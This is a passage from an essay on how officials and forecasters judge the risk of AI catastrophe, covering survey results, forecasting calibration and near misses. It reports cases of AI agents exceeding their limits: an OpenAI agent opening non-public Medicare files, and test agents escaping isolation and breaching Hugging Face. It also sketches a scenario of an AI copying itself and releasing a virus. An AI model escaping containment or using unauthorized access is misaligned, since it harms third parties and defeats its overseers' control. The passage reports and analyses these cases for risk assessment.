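Officials can also do too much. In early 1976 a strain of swine flu infected more than 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Scientists thought it resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, who ran the Centers for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country, and President Gerald Ford announced the programme in March after meeting eminent scientists. Vaccination began in October, and more than 40 million people had been vaccinated by the time the government stopped the programme in December. The virus had not spread beyond the base, but several hundred of those vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, and some 30 of them died.

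It isn't obvious that anyone misjudged the probability of a swine flu pandemic in 1976. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who investigated the vaccination programme for the US health department in 1978, reported that scientists' private estimates ranged from about 2% to 20%. At the 1976 population, a repeat of the 1918 pandemic would have killed about 1.4 million Americans. Even if modern medicine had saved nine in ten of them, a 2% chance would mean 2,800 expected deaths, far more than the vaccine caused. Making the vaccine was therefore a reasonable precaution in March.

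By October, though, months had passed without an outbreak anywhere, and the chance of one that winter had surely fallen. The officials had not decided in advance what evidence would make them stop. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had suggested stockpiling the vaccine and waiting, but under Sencer's plan, making the vaccine and injecting it were a single decision. Neustadt and Fineberg also criticized the scientists for trusting theories too much when they had little evidence. One popular theory was that flu pandemics arrived about once a decade, and the last had been in 1968.

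The incentives in 1976 favoured action. The threat had been identified and had a frightening precedent, and Ford was running for election. If he had turned down a vaccine and a pandemic had followed, voters would have known whom to blame. Nobody could have blamed a British minister in the same way for failing to prepare for a coronavirus that did not yet exist. Sencer was also blamed, and the next administration removed him from his post in February 1977.

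## What do officials believe about AI catastrophe?

A small group of American national security specialists, most of whom work on AI risk, estimate about a one-in-three chance that AI will escape human control within ten years, but most of them put the chance of human extinction below 1%. Researchers know much less about what ministers, legislators and ordinary civil servants believe.

### One chance in three

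The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of them worked or had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. This group included retired generals, former under secretaries and National Security Council staff. The rest were academics and other outside specialists.

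Respondents estimated the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, and 87% of respondents gave at least 10%. Estimates varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%.

The institute has misreported this result. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release from the Institute for Security and Technology, says "33% expected" a loss of control, which confuses a probability with a share of people. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the lead author as saying that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, but at least half of them put the chance at one in three or less.

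It is also unclear what they thought they were estimating. The press release describes AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", but the full report omits those words. An agent that operated outside human control in a company's network for a weekend might therefore count under the report's wording, while the press release's wording would cover only a lasting loss of control.

The estimates fell sharply when the question was about deaths. Among respondents, 40% put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than ten million people before 2050 at 5% or higher, and 26% put it at 10% or higher. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. American adults and AI researchers gave much higher figures when asked similar questions. The question format may explain part of the gap, because the officials picked from ranges of probabilities, some of them very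 low, and the public's estimates were also much lower when a different format offered very low numbers.

Many respondents must therefore expect a loss of control that kills fewer than ten million people. That is possible because officials could lose control gradually, without noticing when it happened. When respondents ranked threats to US national security, 39% put people gradually ceding decisions to AI among their top three. One wrote of human skills that had wasted away and backups that AI had "silently eliminated".

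They worried more about people misusing AI, as the public does. Adversaries' use of AI, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, was a top-three threat for 72%. Of the 25 or so who answered questions on chemical and biological weapons, 70% said that AI already raised the risk of bioweapons or would within three years. Mauro also quotes Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who was surprised because she hears less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have worked in laboratories. The difference may arise because laboratory workers know better how often such work fails, or because security officials more readily imagine someone who wants to make a weapon.

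### Who answered

The institute invited 350 people through its professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and just under a third completed the survey. Of the respondents, 85% worked on AI risks or opportunities in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who already consider AI important. As a hypothetical example, if 30% of the people invited were alarmed about AI and they were twice as likely as the others to respond, they would make up 46% of respondents.

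The Future of Life Institute paid for the survey. It campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Its funding may have affected which questions people were asked and who agreed to spend 40 minutes on them. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour the ones near the top. Sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have wanted to sound responsible. All the respondents were in the United States.

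The survey is still good evidence that experienced officials who follow AI take a loss of control seriously, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped with it, had found this group very hard to reach before. But the 33% shouldn't be read as the view of the US government or even of the Pentagon. Friedman also found that officials in general are overconfident when they answer such questions quickly.

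### How much risk would they accept?

The institute's most quoted finding is that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. In two separate questions, respondents estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 and said how high that chance could be before society should stop pursuing leadership in AI and the economic and strategic benefits that come with it.

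Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions, so the 61% is 34 people. Nine of those 34 chose the same range for both answers. Someone who picked "1% to under 5%" twice might think the risk is 2% and the limit 4%, and so find the risk acceptable. Only 25 people, or 45% of the 56, clearly put the risk above their own limit, so a caption in the full report is wrong to say that "most experts" did.

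The respondents advise on the same policies, but they differed widely in how much risk of mass death they would accept. While 35% set a limit below 1%, 12% would accept a chance of 20% or more, which is at least 20 times as high. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

On the trade-off between speed and safety in developing AI, opinion was close to even.

| Preferred balance | Share of respondents |
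|---|---|
| Strongly prioritize speed | 2% |
| Lean toward speed | 27% |
| Balanced | 38% |
| Lean toward safety | 20% |
| Strongly prioritize safety | 12% |

The institute describes this as a slight tilt toward caution. The two safety answers total 32%, against 29% for speed, but the difference is about three people. There is stronger evidence of caution in another answer: only 10% wanted developers to prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind leading companies are racing to build. Each of the other combinations, such as a highly autonomous system with a narrow purpose, drew between 22% and 28%.

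### "We are fighting the war of 2023 still"

One respondent gave that answer when the researchers asked about the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. Many others said that officials underestimate how fast AI is improving and assume they have more time than they do. Some thought officials overestimate what AI can do now, and several thought officials make both mistakes. One complained that leaders had focused too much on risk.

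The question about how well government understands AI was open-ended, so there are no percentages to report. It also presupposed a gap in understanding, so anyone who answered it had to name one. Respondents were mostly describing other people, and AI specialists are more likely to notice gaps in their colleagues' knowledge than in their own.

Respondents said that senior officials lack technical expertise and that the government has to rely on AI companies to tell it what their products can do. One called the policy community "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Several feared that companies would use the government's reliance on them to shape policy in their own favour. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, described the government's inability to check the companies' claims as one of the survey's key findings.

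An official in this position has more responsibility than a layperson but is no better able to test a model herself. She has to go by the developer's motives and reputation, which could raise or lower her estimate of the danger. But a government, unlike most laypeople, can hire its own engineers. The US Commerce Department has a centre that tests AI models, and in 2025 it published an evaluation of several from the Chinese company DeepSeek. So a little of the capacity that respondents found missing does exist, but a few evaluations fall far short of being able to check any system before the military relies on it.

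Legislators depend on outsiders too. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights invited two professors, Ethan Mollick and Roman Yampolskiy, to help it examine the future of AI. Yampolskiy thinks an existential catastrophe is almost certain. If the committee had invited Yann LeCun in his place, it would have heard the opposite. Members who couldn't judge between the two could form very different beliefs depending on which one they heard.

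### Local officials and members of parliament

Surveys of less specialized officials are older and barely touch on catastrophe. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz et al., 2025) reports surveys of local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The officials expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, along with benefits such as innovation. Slightly more than half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Hatz and colleagues knew of only one earlier survey of American policymakers, which asked 690 local officials about adopting technologies such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery.

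British legislators were no more confident about their own knowledge. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports a YouGov poll in which 44% of members of parliament felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. At least a fifth of MPs must therefore have been optimistic about AI without feeling they understood its effects. They may have been relying on experts, the government's enthusiasm, or a general liking for new technology.

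The specialists in Washington and these local officials and MPs would probably give very different answers about catastrophe. But the surveys were three years apart, and AI progressed rapidly in between, so comparing them would confuse the effect of expertise with the effect of time.

### What governments write down

A government's risk assessments show what its officials were willing to agree on. The UK's National Risk Register gives many dangers scores for likelihood and impact. In the 2023 edition, officials gave a pandemic a 5% to 25% chance within five years and the highest impact score. They classed AI as a "chronic risk", a long-term problem that gradually weakens the economy or national security, and didn't score it. Their examples of harm from AI were disinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness. In 2025 the government moved chronic risks to a separate document.

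In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science concluded that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, though it noted that many experts thought one very unlikely. An official could agree with this whether they put the chance at one in a million or at 5%.

In the United States, Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risks in 2022. The 2024 assessment, by the research organization RAND, covered AI alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites California's SB 53 and a Senate bill co-sponsored by Josh Hawley as signs that policymakers are paying more attention to loss of control. The California law sets a lower threshold for "catastrophic" than most surveys do, since the term can apply to an incident that kills or seriously injures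 just over 50 people.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, names loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. Companies that sign the code agree to estimate the probability and severity of the harm themselves. This produces a written estimate of likelihood, but it also formalizes the dependence on industry that American officials complain about. European regulators can at least question a company's reasoning.

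Officials can help produce a document without sharing all the views in it. A Canadian report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, lists an "existential threat due to loss of control to rogue superintelligence" among the dangers of AI. According to AI Safety Gov Tracker's *AI and National Security*, the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister, co-hosted the workshop that led to the report, but the recommendations were meant to stimulate discussion.

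Officials have a reasonable motive for leaving out the odds, because any number would be a guess and newspapers would report it as fact. But without an estimate, ministers will find it hard to rank the danger against others when they divide up a budget. Before Covid-19, British planners at least had an estimate for new infectious diseases that someone could have challenged.

### What leaders say and what they believe

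Political leaders' public positions are easier to find than their private beliefs and can be a poor guide to them. President Trump's executive orders on AI have prioritized removing barriers over adding restrictions, to promote American leadership in the technology. In January 2026 the Pentagon wrote in its AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon to get the most advanced models to soldiers and intelligence analysts more quickly.

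The Pentagon's sentence compares two risks without denying either. A leader who thinks AI is harmless could have written it, but so could one who fears AI but fears China more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a president believes the chance of catastrophe is 6% if both countries race, 5% if only China does, and 1% if both slow down. Slowing down alone would reduce the risk by one percentage point and might give a rival a decisive advantage. She could refuse to do that and still want an agreement for both countries to slow down, which would reduce the risk by five points. At least until someone offered her that agreement, she would sound the same in public as a president who thought there was no risk.

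The specialists' answers are compatible with this reasoning. About three in five wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10% were opposed, even though few wanted to put safety strongly ahead of speed. However, someone could support limits on these weapons without wanting to slow down AI in general.

American politicians who favour restraint have mostly proposed limits on particular uses of AI, which they can support without believing that superintelligence will ever exist. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to restrict the military's use of AI for lethal force, for spying on Americans and for nuclear weapons, which she presented as common sense. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. That matches private opinion, since 96% of the institute's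 respondents said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons.

Some British politicians have gone further by supporting the campaign group ControlAI's statement, which describes superintelligence as an extinction risk and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. By May 2026 ControlAI reported 125 supporters from several parties, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. Another 2026 proposal would let the government order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency and require ministers to report on possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligence. Eleven MPs sponsored it, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, including John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative. Their stated reason is that AI could threaten national security and human survival, and a government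 without the power to intervene can't acquire it in the middle of a crisis.

In *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, the campaigners describe a public stance as a verifiable signal that a politician understands the issue and cares about it. But a stance doesn't prove either, because a backbencher gives up very little by signing. The people who agree to a meeting about extinction are also probably more open to the idea than those who decline. Even if every supporter were a member of the Commons or the Lords, they would make up fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses combined. The rest may disagree, or nobody may have asked them.

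People can also have stronger concerns about AI than they express publicly. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that respondents to its anonymous survey strongly favoured mandatory regulation, but that this has not led to many public calls for it. The evidence of strong support is thin, because only 42 people answered the questions on cybersecurity, 93% of whom wanted some regulatory standard. Serving officials also can't campaign against their own government's policy. If they have doubts, they may express them only in private or after they leave office, when they no longer make the decisions.

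### The files on the Medicare portal

An official with sound beliefs about AI can still misjudge a danger if she never learns that something has gone wrong. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

An AI agent entered a system that Australian officials were responsible for and opened files, and the officials didn't know for at least ten weeks. This was nothing like a catastrophe, but for most of that time they couldn't have found out by asking the company, however good their relationship with it was, because the company didn't know either.

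Suppose an official in July thought there was a 10% chance that some AI agent had got into one of her department's systems. If AI companies noticed and reported nine out of ten such intrusions within days, hearing nothing should have lowered her estimate to about 1%. If they noticed none until months later, hearing nothing should have left it at 10%. To judge how much the lack of reports should reassure her, she would have needed to know how well the companies monitored their own agents.

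Two failures caused the delay, and they need different remedies. Between August and 10 September, OpenAI knew and the government didn't, so a legal duty to report within three days would have brought the news forward by one to five weeks. No reporting rule would have helped between June and August. In that period, someone would have had to monitor the agent or check the portal's records for suspicious visits. More technical staff in government might have been able to check the records, if they had a reason to look.

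The specialists in the American survey were split on whether reliable signs would precede AI that matches humans in every field, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Among those who answered the cybersecurity questions, none was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits, even assuming the operators noticed, and 48% said the outcome depended entirely on how people had built and deployed the system.

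### Their own danger

No published survey appears to have asked officials how likely an AI catastrophe is to harm them personally. Hatz and colleagues asked about effects on officials' communities and the country. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about national security, the world and what society should accept. Politicians who warn of extinction talk about humanity or their constituents, which is unsurprising because their job is to protect others. So there is no direct evidence on whether officials think they are safer than the people they serve.

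Officials' estimates of catastrophic AI risk also imply a risk to themselves, though perhaps not the one they would guess. An official might see a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least ten million people, including a 0.5% chance of extinction. Ten million people are about 0.12% of the world's population. If every catastrophe short of extinction killed only that many, and she was as vulnerable as anyone else, those catastrophes would add 4.5% × 0.12%, or about 0.005%, to her chance of dying. Extinction would add the full 0.5%, roughly 90 times as much. The two risks would be nearly equal only if the lesser catastrophes killed about a tenth of humanity.

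Her own risk therefore depends mostly on the probability of extinction, which most respondents put below 1%. That answer could mean 0.9% or one in a million, and some of the officials who gave it have probably never worked out which.

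## How can anyone tell whether these judgements are wrong?

Nobody can check judgements about AI catastrophe against outcomes the way a weather forecaster can check her forecasts, because no such catastrophe has happened. If she gives a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days and it rains on 60 of them, her forecasts were too low. The years without an AI catastrophe are only weak evidence of who is too calm or too afraid.

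Researchers can still test these judgements in four ways. They can check whether a person's answers are consistent with one another, whether the answers stay the same when the questions are reworded, how well the person has done on related questions that now have answers, and whether the person responds sensibly to new evidence. Failing a test is a reason to distrust a judgement, but a judgement can pass all four and still be badly wrong.

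### Consistent answers and stable ones

We can find some mistakes without knowing the true risk by checking whether a person's estimates are consistent with each other. Her chance of dying from AI can't be lower than the chance that AI drives humanity extinct in her lifetime. The chance that AI causes human extinction also can't be higher than the chance of extinction from all causes combined, so someone who gives 10% for AI and 5% for all causes has made a mistake.

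People can pass this test with almost any numbers. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for odds instead of percentages, their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Both figures passed the test because they were below the graduates' estimates of the risk of extinction from all causes.

The graduates therefore failed the test of stability. At least one of their answers must be far from the truth, but the test doesn't show which. A stable answer can also be inaccurate. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy would each probably give about the same estimate whether asked for a percentage or for odds, but at least one of them is badly wrong, because LeCun puts the danger near zero and Yampolskiy puts it near certainty.

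### The record on AI progress

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction, so researchers test calibration on similar questions that can be checked. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about extinction and about events that would be decided within a few years. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to resolve. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to results that AI later achieved.

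| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts despite their good record on other questions.

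Later forecasts have also been too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on its panel in late 2025 expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though a reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15, only two more than earlier models had solved combined. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the programming tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, and an Anthropic model reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May, before the survey closed.

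These misses may be weaker evidence against the forecasters than they seem. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some forecasting experts object that AI's abilities tend to improve together, so a forecaster who misjudges one will misjudge the rest. If the four results in the table were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures. If they were closely linked, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the figure for the least likely of them. That is still a bad miss, but all four errors could come from one mistake about the pace of AI between 2022 and 2025.

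Forecasters sometimes overestimate technological progress too. In the same tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

Even people who consistently underestimate AI's abilities may not be underestimating the chance of catastrophe. Extinction requires people to build a dangerous system, lose control of it and then fail to survive, and test scores are mainly evidence about the first step. More capable AI can also help defenders. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* that people can use models that are good at finding security flaws to repair systems as well as to attack them.

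The tournament allowed a more direct check. If people who forecast well in the short run had tended to give high estimates of extinction, that would have been some reason to believe those estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks. The check was weak, since most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI and the groups in the tournament differed little in accuracy. Officials' overconfidence about world affairs is limited evidence for the same reason. It is grounds to doubt their confidence about AI, but it doesn't show whether their estimates are too high or too low.

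People who misjudge the pace of AI can also misjudge their own exposure, especially if they are old and expect to die before dangerous systems arrive.

### Changing one's mind

A person who responds sensibly to evidence has to allow for its pointing either way. Her present estimate should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to reach each of them:

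P(now) = P(incident) × P(after an incident) + P(no incident) × P(after no incident)

Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 5% chance and thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious AI incident in the next year. Her estimate now should equal the average of the estimates she might hold a year from now, weighted by how likely each is. If an incident would raise her estimate to 17%, a year without one should therefore lower it to 2%, because 0.2 × 17% + 0.8 × 2% = 5%. People break this rule if they grow more afraid when an AI misbehaves and also when it behaves well, which they take as a sign that it is hiding something. They also break it if they treat every contained incident as proof that the safeguards work and every uncontained one as a fluke.

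Researchers have to ask the same people again to apply the test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports how its panel's expectations changed between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Panelists rated how important AI would be to society by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

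The superforecasters had started lower than the experts and moved further, which makes sense if AI's progress surprised them more. But about 74% of participants stayed within a point of their first answer, while 15% went higher and 11% went lower. The question was about AI's importance, which could be good or bad.

Someone who expected rapid AI progress learns little from seeing it, so her estimate of the risk may reasonably stay the same. To judge whether she has changed her mind enough, researchers need to know what she expected beforehand. They could ask her in advance which events would raise or lower her estimate, and by how much.

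### What a quiet record can teach

People who learn about a risk from experience often give rare events too little weight. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed this in 2004 by asking students to choose between gambles. Some students read the odds, while others learned them by clicking buttons and seeing what came up. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Among students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking.

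Students typically clicked each button about seven times before choosing. If a large loss has a 10% chance of occurring on each click, the chance of never seeing it in seven clicks is 0.9⁷, or 48%, so many students did not know it existed. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that these students had judged their small samples reasonably well, and that their choices reflected unrepresentative samples rather than underweighting. Later experiments made people see representative samples, which narrowed the gap but did not close it entirely.

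Someone who has used a chatbot every day for three years without harm has good evidence, from about a thousand days of use, that chatbots of this sort don't often hurt their users. That experience is little evidence about a catastrophe that would happen once, especially one caused by a system nobody has built yet. Fox and Hadar's explanation fits this case well, since the mistake would be to treat a sample of today's AI as a sample of all AI. But people also hear about AI catastrophe from films, books and news reports, and in the same line of research, people tend to give small chances too much weight when they read about them. So we can't predict from this research that the public will be too calm.

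Some catastrophes can't appear in anyone's experience. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that this makes history look safer than it was. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, of which 100 suffer a certain kind of disaster. In 90 of those cases it kills everyone. That leaves 910 inhabited planets, and on only ten of them can historians find the disaster in their past. They would put its frequency at 10 in 910, or about 1.1%, although the true chance was 10%. In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance that it leaves no survivors, the share of surviving worlds with the disaster in their past is

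P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

As Q approaches 1, this share falls to zero, however large P is.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas objected in 2024 that this does not bias an observer who uses all her evidence. That evidence includes her own survival, which was more likely if the danger was small. An example from the philosopher John Leslie supports his objection. A prisoner faces a firing squad and every marksman misses. The prisoner could never have observed himself shot dead, but his survival still needs an explanation.

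Whether survival counts as evidence makes little practical difference for AI. After ten safe years, the layperson choosing between experts who put the ten-year risk at 10% and 0.1% should be about 53% confident in the lower estimate if her survival counts as evidence, and 50% if it doesn't. The question matters more for asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions, where scientists draw conclusions from millions of years of history.

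### When disaster only just fails to happen

In a 2008 study of near misses, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to assess the manager of a fictional space mission who had made questionable decisions. His decisions were the same in every version, but people rated him about as highly when the mission escaped disaster by luck as when nothing went wrong, and lower when it failed. In another experiment, people decided whether to keep driving a simulated Mars rover through dangerous weather. Those who knew that earlier missions had come through such weather unharmed were more willing to take the risk. Everyone faced the same odds of damage, but these people seemed to find them less frightening.

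One objection is that a narrow escape is some evidence of safety, because a fragile system would be more likely to break. In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley also found that near misses can make people more careful if the description stresses how close the disaster came.

An incident that does no serious harm can still be a reason to raise an estimate of the risk. Suppose someone thinks the chance that AI agents escape from a test in any given year is either 5% or 50%, and the chance that an escape does serious harm is either 1% or 10%. If she considers each possibility equally likely and assumes at most one escape a year, the chance of serious harm in a year is 27.5% × 5.5%, or about 1.5%. If one escape then happens and does no serious harm, she should be 91% sure that the higher escape rate is right, but only 52% sure that the lower harm rate is right. Her estimate of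 the chance of serious harm next year should therefore rise to about 2.4%.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It had put the AI agents in what it called a "highly isolated environment", with access to an internal service for downloading approved software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that the agents found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because it might hold material related to the test. The immediate harm was limited.

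The alarming reading is that OpenAI really lost control of its agents, and that the harm stayed small because of the target they happened to choose. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the attack, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs a company that tests AI models for deception, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain these.

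The reassuring interpretation is that the agents roughly followed their instructions. OpenAI had prompted them to attack software and had switched off some of their safety restrictions. "It's not gone rogue," the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says in *What OpenAI’s rogue agent really did in the Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He thinks the agent cheated. *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), an article on the conservative news site Townhall, draws on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists to blame engineers who saw a model exploiting the download service and let it continue. It adds that the 1,200 agents were one model run 1,200 times. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI also reported that models' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold under the settings it uses for ChatGPT.

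The facts on each side are mostly compatible. Engineers could have noticed the flaw in the download service without knowing that agents had used it to attack another company. Copies of one model can also work together, as these did. The reassuring facts show that OpenAI could have prevented this attack, but that is less comforting than it sounds, because people will make mistakes with stronger systems too. An AI that pursues a test score through other people's computers can do harm without malice. A 100-fold reduction is welcome, but the figure comes from the company itself, and how much it helps depends on the original attack rate. If a model attacked something in 10% of tasks, the reduction would still leave 1,000 attacks in a million tasks.

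People who find the attack alarming go too far if they treat it as a measurement of the chance of extinction. It showed that the agents could escape a poorly sealed test and cooperate, but not that people would be unable to stop them for good or that an escape would lead to mass death. Someone who had thought such behaviour unlikely should raise her estimate of how often companies will lose control of their agents, but change her estimate of what happens afterwards much less.

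There had been earlier near misses. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company, and that staff always tried to patch the gaps. In April Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models gained unauthorized access, which the company realized after the model emailed a researcher. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. This looks like the pattern Dillon and Tinsley found, in which people treat a lucky escape as a success, though nobody has studied what the staff were thinking. But patching a gap is also a way of learning from it. After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its work and delayed a new model, so it evidently did not take the limited harm as proof of safety.

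The public can learn from near misses only if it hears about them. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose this one, because the laws in California and New York cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

### When fear runs ahead of the danger

Higgins (2026) argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that early reactions to the attack were panicked and that observers too readily accepted the industry's own story about powerful agents. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, says it is "very good storytelling" to call a model "rogue", which he thinks makes it seem almost alive and shifts blame from the company.

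Memorable stories can distort people's sense of how common a danger is. In a 1978 study, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Americans how many people died from various causes each year. Participants overestimated dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated less dramatic ones such as diabetes. They thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. Part of the error arises because people who are unsure of a number tend to guess somewhere in the middle, so they overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones.

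People may think killer robots are more likely than a slow loss of human influence because the robots are easier to picture. But vividness doesn't always have much effect. In the Clearer Thinking study, long descriptions of AI's dangers barely raised people's concern.

Adding detail can make a story more convincing even though it makes the event less likely. At a conference of forecasters in 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some participants for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked others for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The average was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the longer story. Every case of the longer story is also a case of the shorter one, so the longer story can't be more probable:

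P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

A reader may make the same mistake with an account of AI catastrophe in which a system copies itself to hidden servers, bribes a laboratory worker, and releases a virus in three named cities. Each step may sound plausible, but each one lowers the chance that the whole story will happen as described. If each step had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story would have a 51% chance, and most stories about the future include steps that are far less likely than that.

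However, the forecasters who did not read about Poland may have been the ones in error. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted herself, and those given the shorter version may not have been able to think of any reason for a break in relations. Detail can correct an estimate that was too low because people had overlooked a way for the event to happen, as the mechanics did when a diagram left out common faults. A good way to use a detailed scenario is to ask what routes to catastrophe it adds to those already considered, and then estimate the chance of catastrophe by any route.

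Dread can also make people less sensitive to how likely a harm is. In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For the same chances of a painful electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. The questions were hypothetical, and different students saw each version. Still, if people react to extinction as these students did to the shock, they may feel almost as bad about a 1% chance as about a far larger one, and a new estimate that cuts the risk by nine-tenths will give them little relief.

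People can reasonably dread extinction more than other deaths. They may care that humanity would have no future, apart from their own deaths, and may want governments to spend heavily on preventing extinction, even if it is unlikely. They make a mistake only if they judge extinction to be more likely because it horrifies them.

Warnings about AI have a mixed record too. In 2019 OpenAI at first refused to release the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use it for mass disinformation. It released the model later that year after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and GPT-2 was weak by today's standards. Thickstun sees the July announcement as part of the same publicity campaign, meant to make the technology look powerful. The GPT-2 episode shows that a company can be more alarmed than the danger warrants. But a company can take precautions against a harm without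 predicting that it will occur, and a false alarm about one model is weak evidence about much stronger ones.

Too much fear can also do harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the following year as a result. Other researchers think airport delays and a weak economy also changed how people travelled, so fear may account for only some of those deaths. Fear of AI doesn't push people towards an obvious substitute danger like driving, but they can still harm themselves by acting on an inflated estimate. If a 25-year-old stops saving for retirement because she is sure AI will kill everyone first, and the true chance is 2%, she will very probably need the money.
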